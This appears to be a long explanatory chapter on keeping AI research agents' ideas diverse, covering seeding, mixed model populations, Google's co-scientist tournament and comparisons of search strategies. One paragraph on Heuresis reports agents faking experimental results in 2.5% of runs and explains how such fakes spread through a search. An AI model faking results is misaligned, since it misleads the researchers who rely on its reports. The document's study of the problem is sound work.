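Random changes worked for the maze robots because a small neural network still runs after a connection changes. Research code breaks more easily. Juneja and colleagues call mutation a brittle way to change full machine-learning programs, whose parts depend closely on one another. If 60% of random changes left a program working, only 0.6% of programs would still work after ten changes. Changing parameters is safer, since an experiment can run at almost any temperature, dose or network size within a sensible range. The agent then has to explain a result from a setting it would not have chosen.

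### Testing whether a seed has any effect

A coordinator can test a source by giving each seed to the model several times. The overall diversity then has two parts:

within-seed part = mean distance between proposals from the same seed

between-seed part = overall mean distance − within-seed part

If the seeds don't affect the model's proposals, two proposals from different seeds are no further apart than two from the same seed, and the second part is close to zero.

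Suppose a model writes four proposals for reducing honeybee losses, two from a paper on hospital infections and two from a paper on airline schedules. Of the six pairs of proposals, two share a paper and four do not. When the model writes without any papers, the mean distance between proposals is 0.30. The table shows three possible results.

| Result | Distance, same paper | Distance, different papers | Overall | Between-seed part |
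|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model ignores the papers | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |
| The papers widen the set | 0.24 | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| The papers narrow the set | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.10 |

In the last row, the seeds clearly affect the proposals, but the whole set is less varied than it would be without them. A source is therefore useful only if the between-seed part is above zero and overall diversity is above the unseeded level.

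Small samples produce some difference between seeds by chance, so the coordinator can shuffle the seed labels many times and compare the observed between-seed part with its usual size under shuffling. Seeds also introduce their own vocabulary, which inflates embedding distances, so the coordinator should also compare mechanisms or hand-assigned labels.

### Varying the papers

Wang and colleagues used this split in their October 2026 study of retrieved literature. For each topic, they drew ten sets of eight papers with each of five retrieval strategies, and each model wrote five ideas per set. The first strategy sampled from the 100 papers most similar to the topic, and the second from the 100 most cited. The third combined similarity with shared technical terms and citations, the fourth took a core paper and its references, and the fifth followed chains of citations backwards and forwards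 in time.

For 2026 models that reasoned before answering, ideas written from the same set of eight papers were 17.1% to 24.5% less diverse than ideas written without papers. Four strategies still raised overall diversity by 2.5% to 5.9%, because pooling ideas from different sets more than made up for this loss. The citation chains lowered overall diversity by 6.6%, as in the last row of the bee example. Their sets of papers were the most alike, with an average distance of 0.046 between the centres of two sets, compared with 0.066 to 0.115 for the other strategies. Across topics and strategies, ideas tended to be more diverse when the sets were more distinct.

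The gains are small. They are well below the 10% to 18% that the same four strategies achieved with 2025 models, although that figure was based on the full text of each idea instead of its title and core idea. But the study did not test distant papers. Every paper came from a collection of recent machine-learning work chosen for its relevance to the topics, so the seeds were unlikely to lead a model far from its usual ideas.

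The effects also varied by topic. With the 2025 models, all five strategies increased diversity in reinforcement learning, which trains programs through rewards, and reduced it in scientific and cognitive applications. Quality fell in the first topic and rose in the second. A coordinator should therefore repeat the test for each topic and whenever the model changes.

A near-zero between-seed part needs investigating. Under the third strategy, GPT-5.6 Luna's diversity was 0.223 within sets and 0.224 overall, a between-seed part of about 0.001. Under the other strategies, its between-seed part was 0.082 to 0.127, so the model can respond to papers. The sets it received under the third strategy may have been nearly identical.

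The order of the papers mattered as well. Even after Wang and colleagues shuffled each set, the first paper in the list accounted for 21.7% to 34.5% of the measured influence on an idea, depending on the model, compared with an equal share of 12.5%. Putting a different paper first for each agent might therefore be a simple way to get more variety from one set, though the study did not test this.

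### Starting from people

People can supply seeds that are harder to find in a database. For instance, a beekeeper might know that hives near one road keep failing. Even a list of ordinary topics can help, as the assigned topics in *IdeaTaste* did.

*Diversifying Personalized Research Ideation against AI-Induced Homogenization*, from July 2026, describes DivAlign, a system that uses researchers' own histories. For each of 95 AI researchers in five subfields, a model read a biography and up to 15 recent publications. It then wrote a profile covering how the person's work had developed, what tools and datasets they had built, and which problems their work had left open. The model used this profile to propose several research directions and score how well each one fitted the researcher. The fit score averages ratings of whether the researcher could carry out the work, could understand and defend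 it, and would learn something from it.

DivAlign then builds up a set with one direction per researcher, each time adding the candidate with the highest value of

fit − λ × similarity to the closest direction already chosen

where λ sets the penalty for repetition. With λ = 0.1, a candidate with a fit of 0.80 and a similarity of 0.70 scores 0.73. A slightly worse fit of 0.78 with a similarity of 0.40 scores 0.74 and wins.

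The table shows how close each researcher's direction was, on average, to the nearest direction given to someone else.

| Method | Similarity to nearest direction |
|---|---|
| Short profile, one suggestion | 0.704 |
| Detailed profile, best-fitting candidate | 0.663 |
| Detailed profile with a penalty for repetition | 0.608 |

The penalty produced more than half of the improvement, and it only chooses among candidates the model has already written. The extra information about people can account for at most the first improvement, of 0.041. Its contribution may be smaller, because the detailed method also chose from several candidates and personal details change the wording of a proposal.

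The penalty preserved 99.9% of the fit score. A language model produced that score, which also guided the selection, so it is weak evidence that the researchers would like their directions. Still, the pilot with 24 researchers gives a reason to match directions to people, because directions scored 0.765 for the person they were written for and 0.594 for the others.

The model may have been trained on the publications used to build a researcher's profile, in which case the profile mainly steers it toward part of what it already knows. Asking researchers about failed experiments, unusual equipment or unexplained observations would give the model more new information.

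### Learning from surprising results

Experiments can contradict both the model and the people who wrote its training text. Bayesian surprise measures how far a result changes a belief. For a hypothesis that is either true or false, one standard formula is

surprise = q × ln(q/p) + (1 − q) × ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

where p is the probability of the hypothesis before the experiment and q the probability afterwards. A rise from 20% to 90% gives a surprise of 1.15, and a rise from 80% to 90% gives 0.04. Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, in *AUTODISCOVERY*, use Bayesian surprise to guide open-ended discovery, where most earlier systems relied on people to specify the research question.

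*Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* describes a task in which a surprising result gave the agents a new direction. They were studying subliminal learning, in which one model passes on a trait, such as a preference for cats, to another through training data unrelated to that trait. The agents trained the second model through a small set of added weights. As they made this set larger, the effect grew at first but then, unexpectedly, weakened. While looking for the reason, they found that adding the weights only to the model's early layers restored the failed transfer, which appears to be a new result.

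A search also has to keep a surprising result long enough for it to be understood. In a maze task used by Juneja and colleagues, earlier search methods proposed a controller with memory, then abandoned it after unstable early runs. A small model that kept training on the results of its own search returned to the idea, refined it, and beat every other system on that task. Training on those results helped the search persist with an idea that other models had already proposed.

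Experimental results can take a search in new directions, but only from the experiments it runs. If a model studying honeybees never proposes measuring anything outside the hive, its results will not show what happens when beekeepers truck hives between farms.

### Mixing model families

*The Station* (Chung and Du, 2025) introduces a simulated research community in which AI agents from different model families choose their own directions, run experiments, exchange messages and publish papers for one another. The agents worked on 12 mathematical construction problems and two further case studies, and obtained new results on five problems. These included a better lower bound for Erdős's minimum-overlap problem and new arrangements of 604 spheres that all touch a central sphere in 11 dimensions. Besides interacting with other models, the agents received random prompts during periodic "holidays"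 from their work, which gave them another outside source of variation.

*Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of AI Agents in the Wild* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) describes EinsteinArena, a more open community where independent agents work on shared problems and discuss them in forums. By May 2026, its agents had set 11 records, and they reached 604 spheres before the Station did. Neither community's results show what would have happened with copies of a single model.

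The Station also did well on questions without a score. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* gave six agents (three Gemini, two Claude and one GPT) the research questions from three published papers and withheld the findings. The agents rediscovered 62.7% of the findings on average, while single-model systems rediscovered 14.4% to 20.6%. On one task, removing a supervising agent and the periodic self-reviews lowered the Station's rediscovery rate from 75.8% to 57.9%, which was still three times that of the best alternative. The remaining gap may be partly due to the mix of models, the Station's internal literature, or its rule that new agents work alone at first.

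*DEI* (Donaghy and Rastogi, 2026) tested the mix more directly using Core War, a game in which short programs try to crash one another inside a simulated computer. Models wrote and modified the programs, and MAP-Elites sorted them on two measures, the amount of memory they touched and the product of their length and survival time. In the team conditions, four searches ran side by side and shared their best program after each round. Every condition used about 250 model calls per round. The last column shows how often a shared program filled an empty cell in the archive that received it.

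| Condition | Grid coverage | Shared programs that filled an empty cell |
|---|---|---|
| One search with one model | 63.0% | – |
| Four searches with the same model | 59.0% | 9% to 35% |
| Four searches with different models | 80.6% | 42% to 48% |

Using four different models increased coverage, but running four copies of one model did not. There were few runs, and the paper is inconsistent about which team had the higher QD-score, so the coverage result is safer. It also comes from only one game, in which a simulator could measure every program.

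Evidence from single answers is less encouraging. In Tang and Yang's study, ideas from different models were barely further apart than ideas from one framework. Variation between models was also low in Parikh's census, where counting each model's usual answer once gave an effective number of 2.2 answers per category, compared with 8.9 for people.

Repeated search may explain why mixing helped so much more in Core War. Suppose a new direction takes two steps. Model A proposes the first step in one draw out of 5 and the second in one out of 50, and model B's rates are reversed. Either model alone needs about 55 draws on average. If each draw comes from a randomly chosen model and both build on the same archive, each step takes about nine draws, or 18 in all. When the task is to give a single answer, the models can't build on each other's steps. The advantage would also disappear if the same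 step were hard for both models, which their shared preferences make more likely.

A coordinator can choose models by how differently they answer, as well as by who made them. Parikh scored each model by how unlikely its answers were given the other models' answers, in bits, where one extra bit means half as likely. Models from leading American companies averaged 1.54 and those from Chinese companies 1.59, so pairing one with the other may add little variation. Small open models averaged 2.33, and models tuned by hobbyists or tuned to play characters averaged 2.50. Models from the same family also shared rare answers more often than chance would predict, which is a reason to avoid filling a population with models from one family.

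### The price of outside variation

Unusual sources produce more failures. Phi-4 was the most distinctive model in Parikh's census, but in a sample of 22 answers that only it had given, 15 were valid. The invalid answers included "barometer" as a kind of weather.

Adding retrieved papers did less harm in the study by Wang and colleagues. With the 2025 models, average feasibility fell from 6.06 out of 10 without papers to between 5.47 and 5.84 with them, while significance rose slightly. Those papers were all relevant to the topic, and random ones would probably lower feasibility more. Suppose that one in 20 proposals from a suitable seed takes a direction the model would almost never reach otherwise, and that a quarter of those proposals are usable. Getting one usable proposal then takes about 80 drafts from suitable seeds. If only one random seed in 50 is suitable, it takes about 4,000 drafts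 from random seeds. Random seeds are therefore most useful when drafts take little compute and many directions are missing, any of which the coordinator would welcome.

Later stages can remove this variation. Juneja and colleagues used a second model to write the code, and it replaced the chosen hypothesis with its own ideas until they instructed it not to. In the Station's open-ended tasks, GPT-5.5 wrote the periodic self-reviews for every agent, including the Claude and Gemini ones. This could help an agent notice its own model's blind spots, but it also lets GPT-5.5's preferences influence every research direction.

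A shared judge is a bigger risk, because even a modest penalty for unusual proposals can remove most of them within a few rounds. The judge may also be right to reject many of them. In the Station study, one of a paper's authors rated 24 of the agents' proposals that fell outside that paper's findings and scored 75% of them 1 or 2 out of 5, mainly because they concentrated on minor details. The author may have favoured the paper's own approach, but variation from outside the model doesn't by itself make a proposal worth pursuing.

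A coordinator can check whether selection is discarding the variety that the seeds added by recording each proposal's seed and calculating the between-seed part of the variation before and after the judge chooses. If that part falls from 0.16 to 0.04, selection has removed most of the added variety. Ranking proposals only against others from the same seed would protect this variety, as niches do, provided that a seed with no usable proposals can lose its place.

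## What Google's AI co-scientist does to vary its hypotheses

Google's AI co-scientist generates, judges and selects hypotheses in one program. A scientist enters a research goal, and the system returns ranked hypotheses with suggested experiments. All its agents run on Google's Gemini language models. Google shared early results in 2025, and *Nature* published the paper by Gottweis and colleagues on 19 May 2026. In its announcement, Google DeepMind (2026) compares finding good hypotheses to finding needles in a haystack, so it is important to know how much of the range of possible hypotheses the system covers.

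### One question through the system

One of the system's tests concerned cf-PICIs, short pieces of DNA that spread between bacteria and can carry genes for antibiotic resistance. A cf-PICI builds its own protein shell but needs a tail from a phage, a virus that infects bacteria, to get into a new cell. Phage tails usually fit only a few kinds of bacteria, yet the same cf-PICIs turn up in very different species. Researchers at Imperial College London had worked out why but had not yet published their finding. They gave the system a short background document and asked it for an explanation.

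A supervisor agent breaks such a goal into tasks, shares out computing resources and runs the other agents in parallel, according to Google's *4 ways researchers are collaborating with Co-Scientist to solve big problems*. The generation agent then writes hypotheses using four strategies:

- It searches the web and builds on the papers it finds.
- It writes a debate between imaginary experts, and takes the hypothesis they end with.
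- It looks for intermediate assumptions that would lead to a discovery if they were true, and assembles them into a hypothesis.
- It reads the existing hypotheses and a summary of the run so far, then looks for areas that they leave out.

All four strategies can add diversity. Web search brings in text that the model did not write. The imaginary experts, like the random personas in the product study, can draw only on what the model has already learned. Building a hypothesis from assumptions could lead the model to ideas it would rarely reach in one step, as in the earlier example of a direction three steps away. The fourth strategy is the closest to novelty search, because it uses a record of earlier candidates to choose where to look next. However, a model identifies the gaps in that record, so it may overlook the areas it would never have proposed anyway.

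A reflection agent reviews each hypothesis. It first does a quick review to discard those that look wrong or unoriginal. In later reviews, it searches the literature, checks the underlying assumptions one at a time, and checks whether the hypothesis explains known experimental results. These reviews reduce diversity, but some of what they remove isn't useful, such as a hypothesis that contradicts well-established results on phage tails. The first review is riskier because it doesn't include a literature search. Without one, the agent rated already published ideas as very likely novel. The first review may also reject an unfamiliar idea before another agent has examined it properly.

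### The proximity graph

The proximity agent estimates how similar the hypotheses are, taking the research goal into account, and links similar ones in a graph. If three hypotheses about cf-PICIs all involved borrowed phage tails and a fourth involved direct contact between bacteria, the first three would form a cluster that excluded the fourth.

The system uses the graph to find duplicates, to choose which hypotheses to compare with each other, and to show the scientist a range of ideas instead of ten versions of one. But it gives a hypothesis no extra points for being unlike the others, and no cell in a grid protects that hypothesis from being outranked. Novelty search could use the same similarities to score hypotheses. Removing duplicates saves effort, but neither that nor showing a range of ideas makes the system generate hypotheses less like the ones it already has.

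The graph may still protect some unusual hypotheses by accident, through its effect on the tournament.

### The tournament

The ranking agent compares hypotheses in pairs and gives each an Elo rating, a system that chess players use to estimate strength from wins and losses. Every hypothesis starts at 1200. Before a match between A and B, the ratings imply a chance that A will win:

expected score of A = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A)/400))

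new rating of A = old rating + K × (result − expected score)

The result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K sets how far one match can move a rating. Suppose a new hypothesis about direct contact, rated 1200, is matched against one about borrowed tails, rated 1300. The new hypothesis has an expected score of 0.36. With K at 32, a common value in chess, a win would raise its rating by 32 × 0.64, or 20.5 points, to 1220.5, and lower the other's to 1279.5. A loss would lower its rating by only 11.5 points, because a loss was the more likely result given the two ratings.

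The model decides matches between lower-ranked hypotheses in a single turn. For top-ranked hypotheses, it writes a debate over several turns about their novelty, correctness and how easily an experiment could test them. Novelty here means difference from the literature, so ten hypotheses with the same new mechanism could all do well.

A tournament on its own removes diversity, because the top of a single ranking can fill up with one kind of idea. But the system pairs similar hypotheses more often than dissimilar ones, and under the standard rating formula the winner gains as many points as the loser loses. If hypotheses played only within their own cluster, every cluster would keep an average rating of 1200, however little the judge liked it. The best hypothesis in an unpopular cluster could then reach a high rating, much as a slow robot can keep its cell in MAP-Elites.

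But crowded clusters would have an advantage. If ratings within each cluster had a standard deviation of 100 points, the best of 20 hypotheses would average about 1387 and the best of three about 1285. The best version of the idea that Gemini writes most often would then lead by about 100 points without winning any matches against the alternative. In practice, the system also arranges matches between clusters and gives priority to new and highly rated hypotheses, which weakens both this advantage and any protection for unusual ideas. Gottweis and colleagues use similarity to make comparisons more informative, so any such protection is a side effect.

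### Evolution and meta-review

The evolution agent writes new hypotheses based on highly ranked ones. It can use the literature to fill gaps in an idea, simplify it, make it more practical, or combine the best parts of several ideas. These operations tend to reduce diversity because the new hypotheses resemble the highly ranked ones, although combining two distant ideas can open a new direction. Another operation tends to increase diversity by asking the model to write a hypothesis that differs from a group of existing ones.

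The co-scientist keeps the old version of a hypothesis when it writes a new one. The new version enters the tournament with a rating of 1200 and has to beat the old one, so a bad rewrite can't erase a good idea, whereas in EvoGens it can. But a stored idea with a low rating gets few matches, and few new hypotheses are built from it. Unlike MAP-Elites, the co-scientist mostly builds on winners, so the low-rated ideas it stores are less likely to lead to better ones.

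Finally, a meta-review agent reads the reviews and debates, looks for recurring criticisms, and writes feedback that the system adds to the other agents' prompts in the next round. The system doesn't retrain Gemini during a run, so it learns from earlier rounds through this feedback. The agent also writes an overview of promising research areas.

The feedback could increase or reduce diversity. An overview that lists five areas can send the generation agent to a neglected one. But every agent receives the same advice, and in *IdeaTaste*, a shared map of crowded areas did little to separate agents. If reviewers often find hypotheses too speculative, the advice will make the whole next batch more cautious.

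### When Gemini writes, compares and improves

The same model family writes the hypotheses, reviews them, argues both sides of the debates, improves the winners and summarises the lessons. A bias toward familiar mechanisms can therefore affect every stage.

With a judge as biased as the one in the earlier example, an unusual proposal would beat an equally good ordinary one 36% of the time, which corresponds to an Elo rating about 100 points lower. Playing more matches would measure that gap more precisely but wouldn't close it, and a longer debate wouldn't help if the same model judged the arguments. Nobody has measured whether Gemini has a bias of this size in the tournament.

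Adding other companies' models would probably increase variety only slightly. Bisht and colleagues found only a small gain from using ten models instead of one. For comparison, they also measured the variety of ten hypotheses about ten different papers. One model's hypotheses about a single paper were less varied, and mixing models closed about a fifth of that gap in materials science and about a tenth in biology. The increase appeared for every paper, so it is real, but what a model is given to read seems to affect variety much more than the choice of model. This favours the co-scientist's web search over its simulated debates as a source of variety.

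Those figures describe single answers, however, while the co-scientist runs a repeated search. Mixing models worked better in the Core War experiments, which also used repeated search. A different model might also be more useful for judging hypotheses than for writing them, because the judge's preferences determine which hypotheses later ones build on.

Scientists can intervene during a run by refining the goal, adding reviews or entering their own hypotheses in the tournament. Gemini still ranks those hypotheses against the others.

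### What the ratings measure

The supervisor tracks how well each way of producing hypotheses performs, such as writing new ones or improving old ones, and uses this to decide which agents to run next. This is a sensible way to allocate compute for quality, but it is a poor measure of how much each strategy adds to variety. Suppose the literature strategy wins 60% of its matches with ideas from one cluster, and the divergent strategy wins 40% with ideas from six. Judged by win rate, the first strategy is better, but dropping the second would lose most of the clusters. To measure a strategy's contribution to variety, a developer would have to remove it, keep total compute fixed, and count the distinct hypotheses the system still produced.

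Gottweis and colleagues tested whether longer runs produce better ideas. Across 203 research goals, later hypotheses in a run tended to have higher Elo ratings than earlier ones. The system's own judge supplied those ratings, and they would also rise if every later hypothesis refined the same early idea.

Google's researchers checked the ratings on difficult science questions with known answers. Answers with higher ratings were more often correct, and the top-rated answer was right 78.4% of the time. Research hypotheses don't have known answers, so this test can't show how the judge treats an unfamiliar idea that might turn out to be right.

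Human experts then compared the co-scientist with three ordinary language models on 11 research goals. They gave its output an average of 3.64 out of 5 for novelty and 3.09 for impact, and an average rank of 2.36, where 1 was best. These were the best averages of the four systems, but with so few goals they are only suggestive. The experts also judged one output at a time, and Ding and colleagues point out that this can't reveal whether many ideas follow the same few templates.

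The closest thing to a population measurement comes from outside Google. Tang and Yang's rebuilt version of the co-scientist had a breadth of 0.563, compared with 0.546 for a single prompt. This is weak evidence about Google's own system because most of the runs used small models. Each run also contributed only one idea, so the figure measures how much separate runs differ, not the range of hypotheses within one run.

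### The laboratory cases

The system's top-ranked hypothesis on the cf-PICI question was that the shells interact with tails from many different phages, which lets cf-PICIs enter many kinds of bacteria. This matched the laboratory's unpublished finding. Gottweis and colleagues report that the system took two days.

The reasoning is impressive, but *New Scientist* reported in 2025 that the background material given to the system included the laboratory's own 2023 paper, which had already shown that cf-PICIs take phage tails. The researchers had assumed that the tails came only from phages in the same cell, an assumption that did not constrain the system. José Penadés, who led the laboratory's work, told the magazine that all the pieces were already published and that the system had put them together. The system therefore went one step beyond a paper that people had chosen for it. The case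 does not show whether Gemini, given that paper, would have proposed the same mechanism in response to a single prompt, or to one prompt out of a thousand.

The lower-ranked suggestions are more informative about variety. The system also proposed studying how cf-PICIs insert themselves into different genomes, whether they have other ways into a cell, what helper phages and the environment contribute, and whether cf-PICIs spread by other routes. Penadés told the BBC that these four ideas all made sense, and that his team had never considered one of them and had begun working on it. A system that returned only its top-ranked hypothesis would have left that idea out.

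This is good evidence that the co-scientist can widen a particular laboratory's options. It is weaker evidence of reach, because an idea that is new to a team of microbiologists can still be one of Gemini's most common answers to the question. If a thousand laboratories asked about cf-PICIs, they might all get the same suggestion, and each might find it unexpected.

In two other cases, researchers tested proposed treatments. For acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer, experts selected five existing drugs from the system's suggestions, and three inhibited cancer cells in the laboratory. The team also tested three suggested drugs that had no earlier laboratory evidence against this cancer, and one, KIRA6, inhibited several leukaemia cell lines. For liver fibrosis, a build-up of scar tissue, the system proposed targets among the proteins that control which genes are active, and drugs against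 some of them reduced signs of scarring in small lab-grown tissues. One outside researcher told *New Scientist* that those drugs were already well known to act against fibrosis.

Both cases show that some highly ranked hypotheses hold up in experiments, and most idea generators lack such evidence. Experts chose which suggestions to test, so the success rates reflect their judgement as well as the system's ranking. Testing some low-ranked hypotheses from small clusters too would have helped show whether the tournament discards useful variety. If those hypotheses worked as often as the top-ranked ones, the tournament would be reducing diversity without improving the success rate.

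### Robin

*Nature* published a paper on a second system, Robin, on the same day. FutureHouse, a research organisation, built it for experimental biology. Nature Asia reports that Robin uses OpenAI's o4-mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.7, and that its developers applied it to dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. Robin first chose to target retinal cells' ability to clear away debris, then proposed drugs that might strengthen it.

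Choosing the target first narrows the search early. Thirty drugs that act on one process are less varied than ten drugs for each of three processes, and if the process is the wrong one, varying the drugs will not correct the mistake. The co-scientist can keep considering hypotheses about different mechanisms throughout a run.

Robin's advantage is that it feeds laboratory results back into its research. According to Clinical Laboratory International, people carried out the experiments, an agent called Finch analysed the data, and human analysts confirmed its conclusions from the same raw data. Robin then suggested a follow-up study of how one promising drug worked, which identified a possible new drug target. Unlike another round of debate between simulated experts, measurements from retinal cells can contradict both models' predictions. The papers on both systems call for better access to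 negative and unpublished results, which would give their agents information missing from the published record.

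## Comparing search strategies by running the experiments

The co-scientist's tournament measures how Gemini ranks hypotheses, not whether they work. Agents that do machine-learning research can often run an experiment and get a score within hours, so researchers can give several search strategies the same budget and compare what each one finds. In these comparisons, variety has helped mainly by keeping agents from repeating the same failures, and it has not reliably led to better ideas.

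### Six strategies in *Heuresis*

*Heuresis* (2026) compares six search strategies on three machine-learning problems: training a language model from scratch, training a program through rewards, and making a model forget chosen material. Greedy search, the baseline, builds only on the best result so far. MAP-Elites and Go-Explore use archives, and a fourth strategy divides the candidates among islands. The other two, Curiosity and Omni, favor new ideas most strongly, and Omni uses a model to judge what is interesting. *Heuresis* reports 3,222 scored runs, and an even split would give each strategy about 180 runs per problem.

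The search strategy changed how good, varied and novel the ideas were, but no strategy expanded the quality-novelty frontier. An idea is on this frontier if no other idea beats it on one measure without being worse on the other. Suppose three ideas form the frontier, with quality and novelty scores of 9 and 2, 6 and 5, and 3 and 8. Adding more ideas near 3 and 8 makes the population more novel but leaves the frontier where it was. An idea with a quality of 6 and a novelty of 8 would expand it.

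No idea was rated "Original", and only a few had as little as "Minor Similarity" to earlier work. Only one of those few reached the top ten for quality across all strategies and problems. If the runs were independent, finding no original idea in 3,222 would put the true rate below about one in 1,000, with 95% confidence. This limit is rough because the runs in a search build on one another, but the archives clearly did not make original ideas common.

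These results favour the view that diversity objectives only spread agents out, but the comparison put new ideas at a disadvantage because known recipes have had years of tuning. Juneja and colleagues point out that an experiment's score mixes the merit of an idea with the quality of its execution. An untuned transformer, the design behind most language models, can score below an older design that it would beat after tuning. Some novel ideas in *Heuresis* may have missed the frontier for this reason. Rating a sample of human papers on the same scale would show how hard it is to earn "Original".

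*Heuresis* also confirmed 40 cases in 1,628 runs (2.5%) of agents faking a result. This matters because a search selects for high scores. At that rate, a search with 180 runs would contain about four fakes. If one of them outscored every genuine result, greedy search would build on it from then on. In MAP-Elites, the fake would initially occupy only one cell, but the search could still copy it into others. A coordinator therefore needs some form of fraud detection whichever strategy it chooses.

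### Evidence that variety helps

The best evidence that variety helps comes from *What Does It Take to Be a Good AI Research Agent?* (Audran-Reiss, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues, 2025). They studied 11,000 attempts at MLE-bench, a set of 75 past competitions from the data-science website Kaggle. The attempts used six language models and took 264,000 GPU-hours. An agent earns a medal in a competition if its score would have ranked high enough among the human entrants.

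Each attempt began with up to five draft solutions. Audran-Reiss and colleagues recorded what kind of machine-learning model each draft planned to train, such as decision trees or an image network, and calculated the Shannon entropy of these plans. Runs with higher entropy tended to win more medals (correlation of 0.57).

The control program had a large effect on variety. When the model o3 ran inside the program AIDE, 70% of its drafts used one of two designs. Inside another program, AIRA-Greedy, the four most common designs made up 68% of drafts. AIRA-Greedy shows the model its earlier drafts and prompts it for a different solution each time, simple at first and more complex later.

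Audran-Reiss and colleagues then tested whether variety causes better results. They ran DeepSeek-R1 on 22 of the competitions, ten times each, with two control programs. In one condition, they removed the prompts that encouraged variety and told the agents to propose ideas similar to their earlier drafts. The share of attempts that won a medal fell by 6.9 percentage points with one program and 8.4 with the other.

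About half of this loss came from two competitions on text normalisation, which converts written forms such as dates into the words a person would say. Agents told to be similar repeatedly tried to use T5, a language model, and ran out of time. Agents with varied drafts sometimes made the same mistake, but they had other drafts that worked. Variety therefore helped partly by giving agents alternatives when they could not implement an approach. Audran-Reiss and colleagues expect this benefit to shrink as models get better at coding, and suggest that variety may then matter more for finding good solutions. Their experiment could not test that second benefit separately.

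### Evidence that variety makes no difference

Zou, Lam and colleagues (2026) found no significant association between variety and performance in *FML-bench*. They gave six agents 18 machine-learning tasks, including protecting privacy, reducing unfairness and learning new categories without forgetting old ones. Each agent started from a working program and had 100 experiments to improve it. All the agents used GPT-5.4 and the same code editor, so any differences should come from how they searched. Each agent ran three times on each task, for a total of 324 runs.

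To prevent cheating, the agents could edit only certain files and never saw the data for the final test. Zou and colleagues measured performance as

improvement = max(0, (final score − starting score) / |best possible score − worst possible score|)

with the sign reversed for tasks where lower scores are better. They also converted each version of the code into an embedding and grouped similar versions into clusters. The table shows how many clusters each agent produced per 100 valid experiments and how far it moved from the starting program.

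| Agent | Search strategy | Clusters | Farthest distance from start | Average improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist v2 | Tree search that extends the best result first | 4.7 | 140 | 0.193 |
| Autoresearch | Greedy search | 3.4 | 111 | 0.192 |
| AIDE | Tree search that improves the best program and repairs broken ones | 3.6 | 73 | 0.178 |
| OpenEvolve | Islands with MAP-Elites grids | 8.0 | 42 | 0.151 |
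| AI Scientist v1 | A separate series of experiments for each idea | 6.3 | 123 | 0.132 |
| AIRA | Tree search that balances high scores against rarely tried branches | 4.1 | 71 | 0.132 |

Across the 324 runs, the correlation between the number of clusters and improvement was only 0.012. Autoresearch, the simplest strategy, almost matched the most complex one. OpenEvolve produced the most clusters but stayed closest to the starting program, so its archive increased variety only near that program.

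OpenEvolve is a weak test of quality-diversity in general. Its grids sorted programs by code length and by how much their text differed from that of other programs, which reveals little about how a program works. A search can fill such a grid without getting closer to a solution, as in the mazes where robots varied only the direction they faced. OpenEvolve also drew 70% of its parents from a list of the highest scorers, which gave unusual programs fewer chances to be parents.

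*AI Research Agents for Machine Learning* compared greedy, tree and evolutionary searches on MLE-bench and found that performance depended heavily on how each strategy was combined with the prompts used to write and modify programs. A poor result for one archive-based agent may therefore reflect a bad combination of search strategy and prompts.

### Why the two studies disagree

The correlation of 0.57 may mostly reflect differences between language models. In the MLE-bench data, o3 and two open models from OpenAI formed a cluster with high variety and many medals, while Llama Maverick, Devstral and CWM formed a cluster with lower variety and fewer medals. A stronger model may know more approaches and also implement them better. Two equally sized clusters that lie 2.3 within-cluster standard deviations apart on both measures would produce a correlation of 0.57, even if variety made no difference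 within either cluster. Zou and colleagues avoided this problem by using one model throughout.

The prompt experiment is better evidence because it also used a single model. But it shows only that making agents unusually similar is harmful. Making them more varied than usual might not help, since performance could rise steeply at first as variety increases and then level off. Audran-Reiss and colleagues also raised and lowered the temperature after removing the prompts for variety, but this did not change the medal rate. That is weak evidence against adding variety, because temperature may barely affect which approaches an agent plans and can also affect how well it writes code.

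Another difference between the tasks is that an agent on MLE-bench has to produce a working solution from nothing, while an agent on FML-bench starts with one. Suppose the agent has a 60% chance of being able to implement any given approach. Five drafts with different approaches would all fail only 1% of the time, while five versions of one approach would all fail 40% of the time. This protection against every draft failing is valuable on MLE-bench but matters much less on FML-bench, where the agent can fall back on the starting program.

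Audran-Reiss and colleagues measured variety in the plans of the first five drafts, while Zou and colleagues counted clusters of code over a whole run. Zou and colleagues' correlation also combines tasks with very different average improvements, about 0.01 on one and about 0.9 on another, so differences between tasks could hide a benefit from variety within each one. Ranking the runs within each task before combining them would be a better test.

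Zou and colleagues suggest that the value of broad search depends on how common improvements are. They call a task dense if small changes to the program often raise its score and sparse if most changes achieve nothing. Greedy search should do well on dense tasks but get stuck on sparse ones. They estimated density from the agents' gains per unit of distance from the starting program, then compared the nine densest tasks with the nine sparsest. On the dense tasks, Autoresearch's greedy search had an average improvement of 0.349, compared with 0.239 for OpenEvolve. On the sparse tasks, Autoresearch averaged 0.035, OpenEvolve 0.062 and AI Scientist v2 0.067.

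This pattern resembles the maze results, but most of the difference on sparse tasks comes from one task, in which a program must recognise digits with misleading colours. Without that task, the sparse averages are 0.031 for Autoresearch, 0.040 for OpenEvolve and 0.045 for AI Scientist v2. Scores on the digit task also varied widely between runs.

The labels are also questionable, because they depend on how well the same agents performed. One privacy task counts as dense even though three of the six agents never beat its starting program in the final test. The distinction also doesn't explain why the two studies disagree about variety, since the correlation between clusters and improvement was close to zero in both groups (−0.050 for dense tasks and 0.026 for sparse ones). The idea that variety protects against repeated failure explains more, because it fits both the T5 example and the lack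 of benefit when agents start with a working program.

### What archives achieve with exact scores

FunSearch and AlphaEvolve use archives under much better conditions. Both work on problems where a program can test and score every candidate, so no judge has to guess whether an unusual idea is promising. In AlphaEvolve, a language model rewrites programs stored in islands with archives like those of MAP-Elites.

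These searches have produced results that were new and better than earlier ones. Juneja and colleagues credit FunSearch with new constructions in extremal combinatorics, which studies how large a collection can be before it must contain a certain pattern. They credit AlphaEvolve with improving classical algorithms for multiplying matrices, the tables of numbers used throughout computing. They note that both systems relied on many samples and repeated tests. This approach suits short mathematical programs because a search can test many failed rewrites quickly, whereas an experiment that trains a model may take hours.

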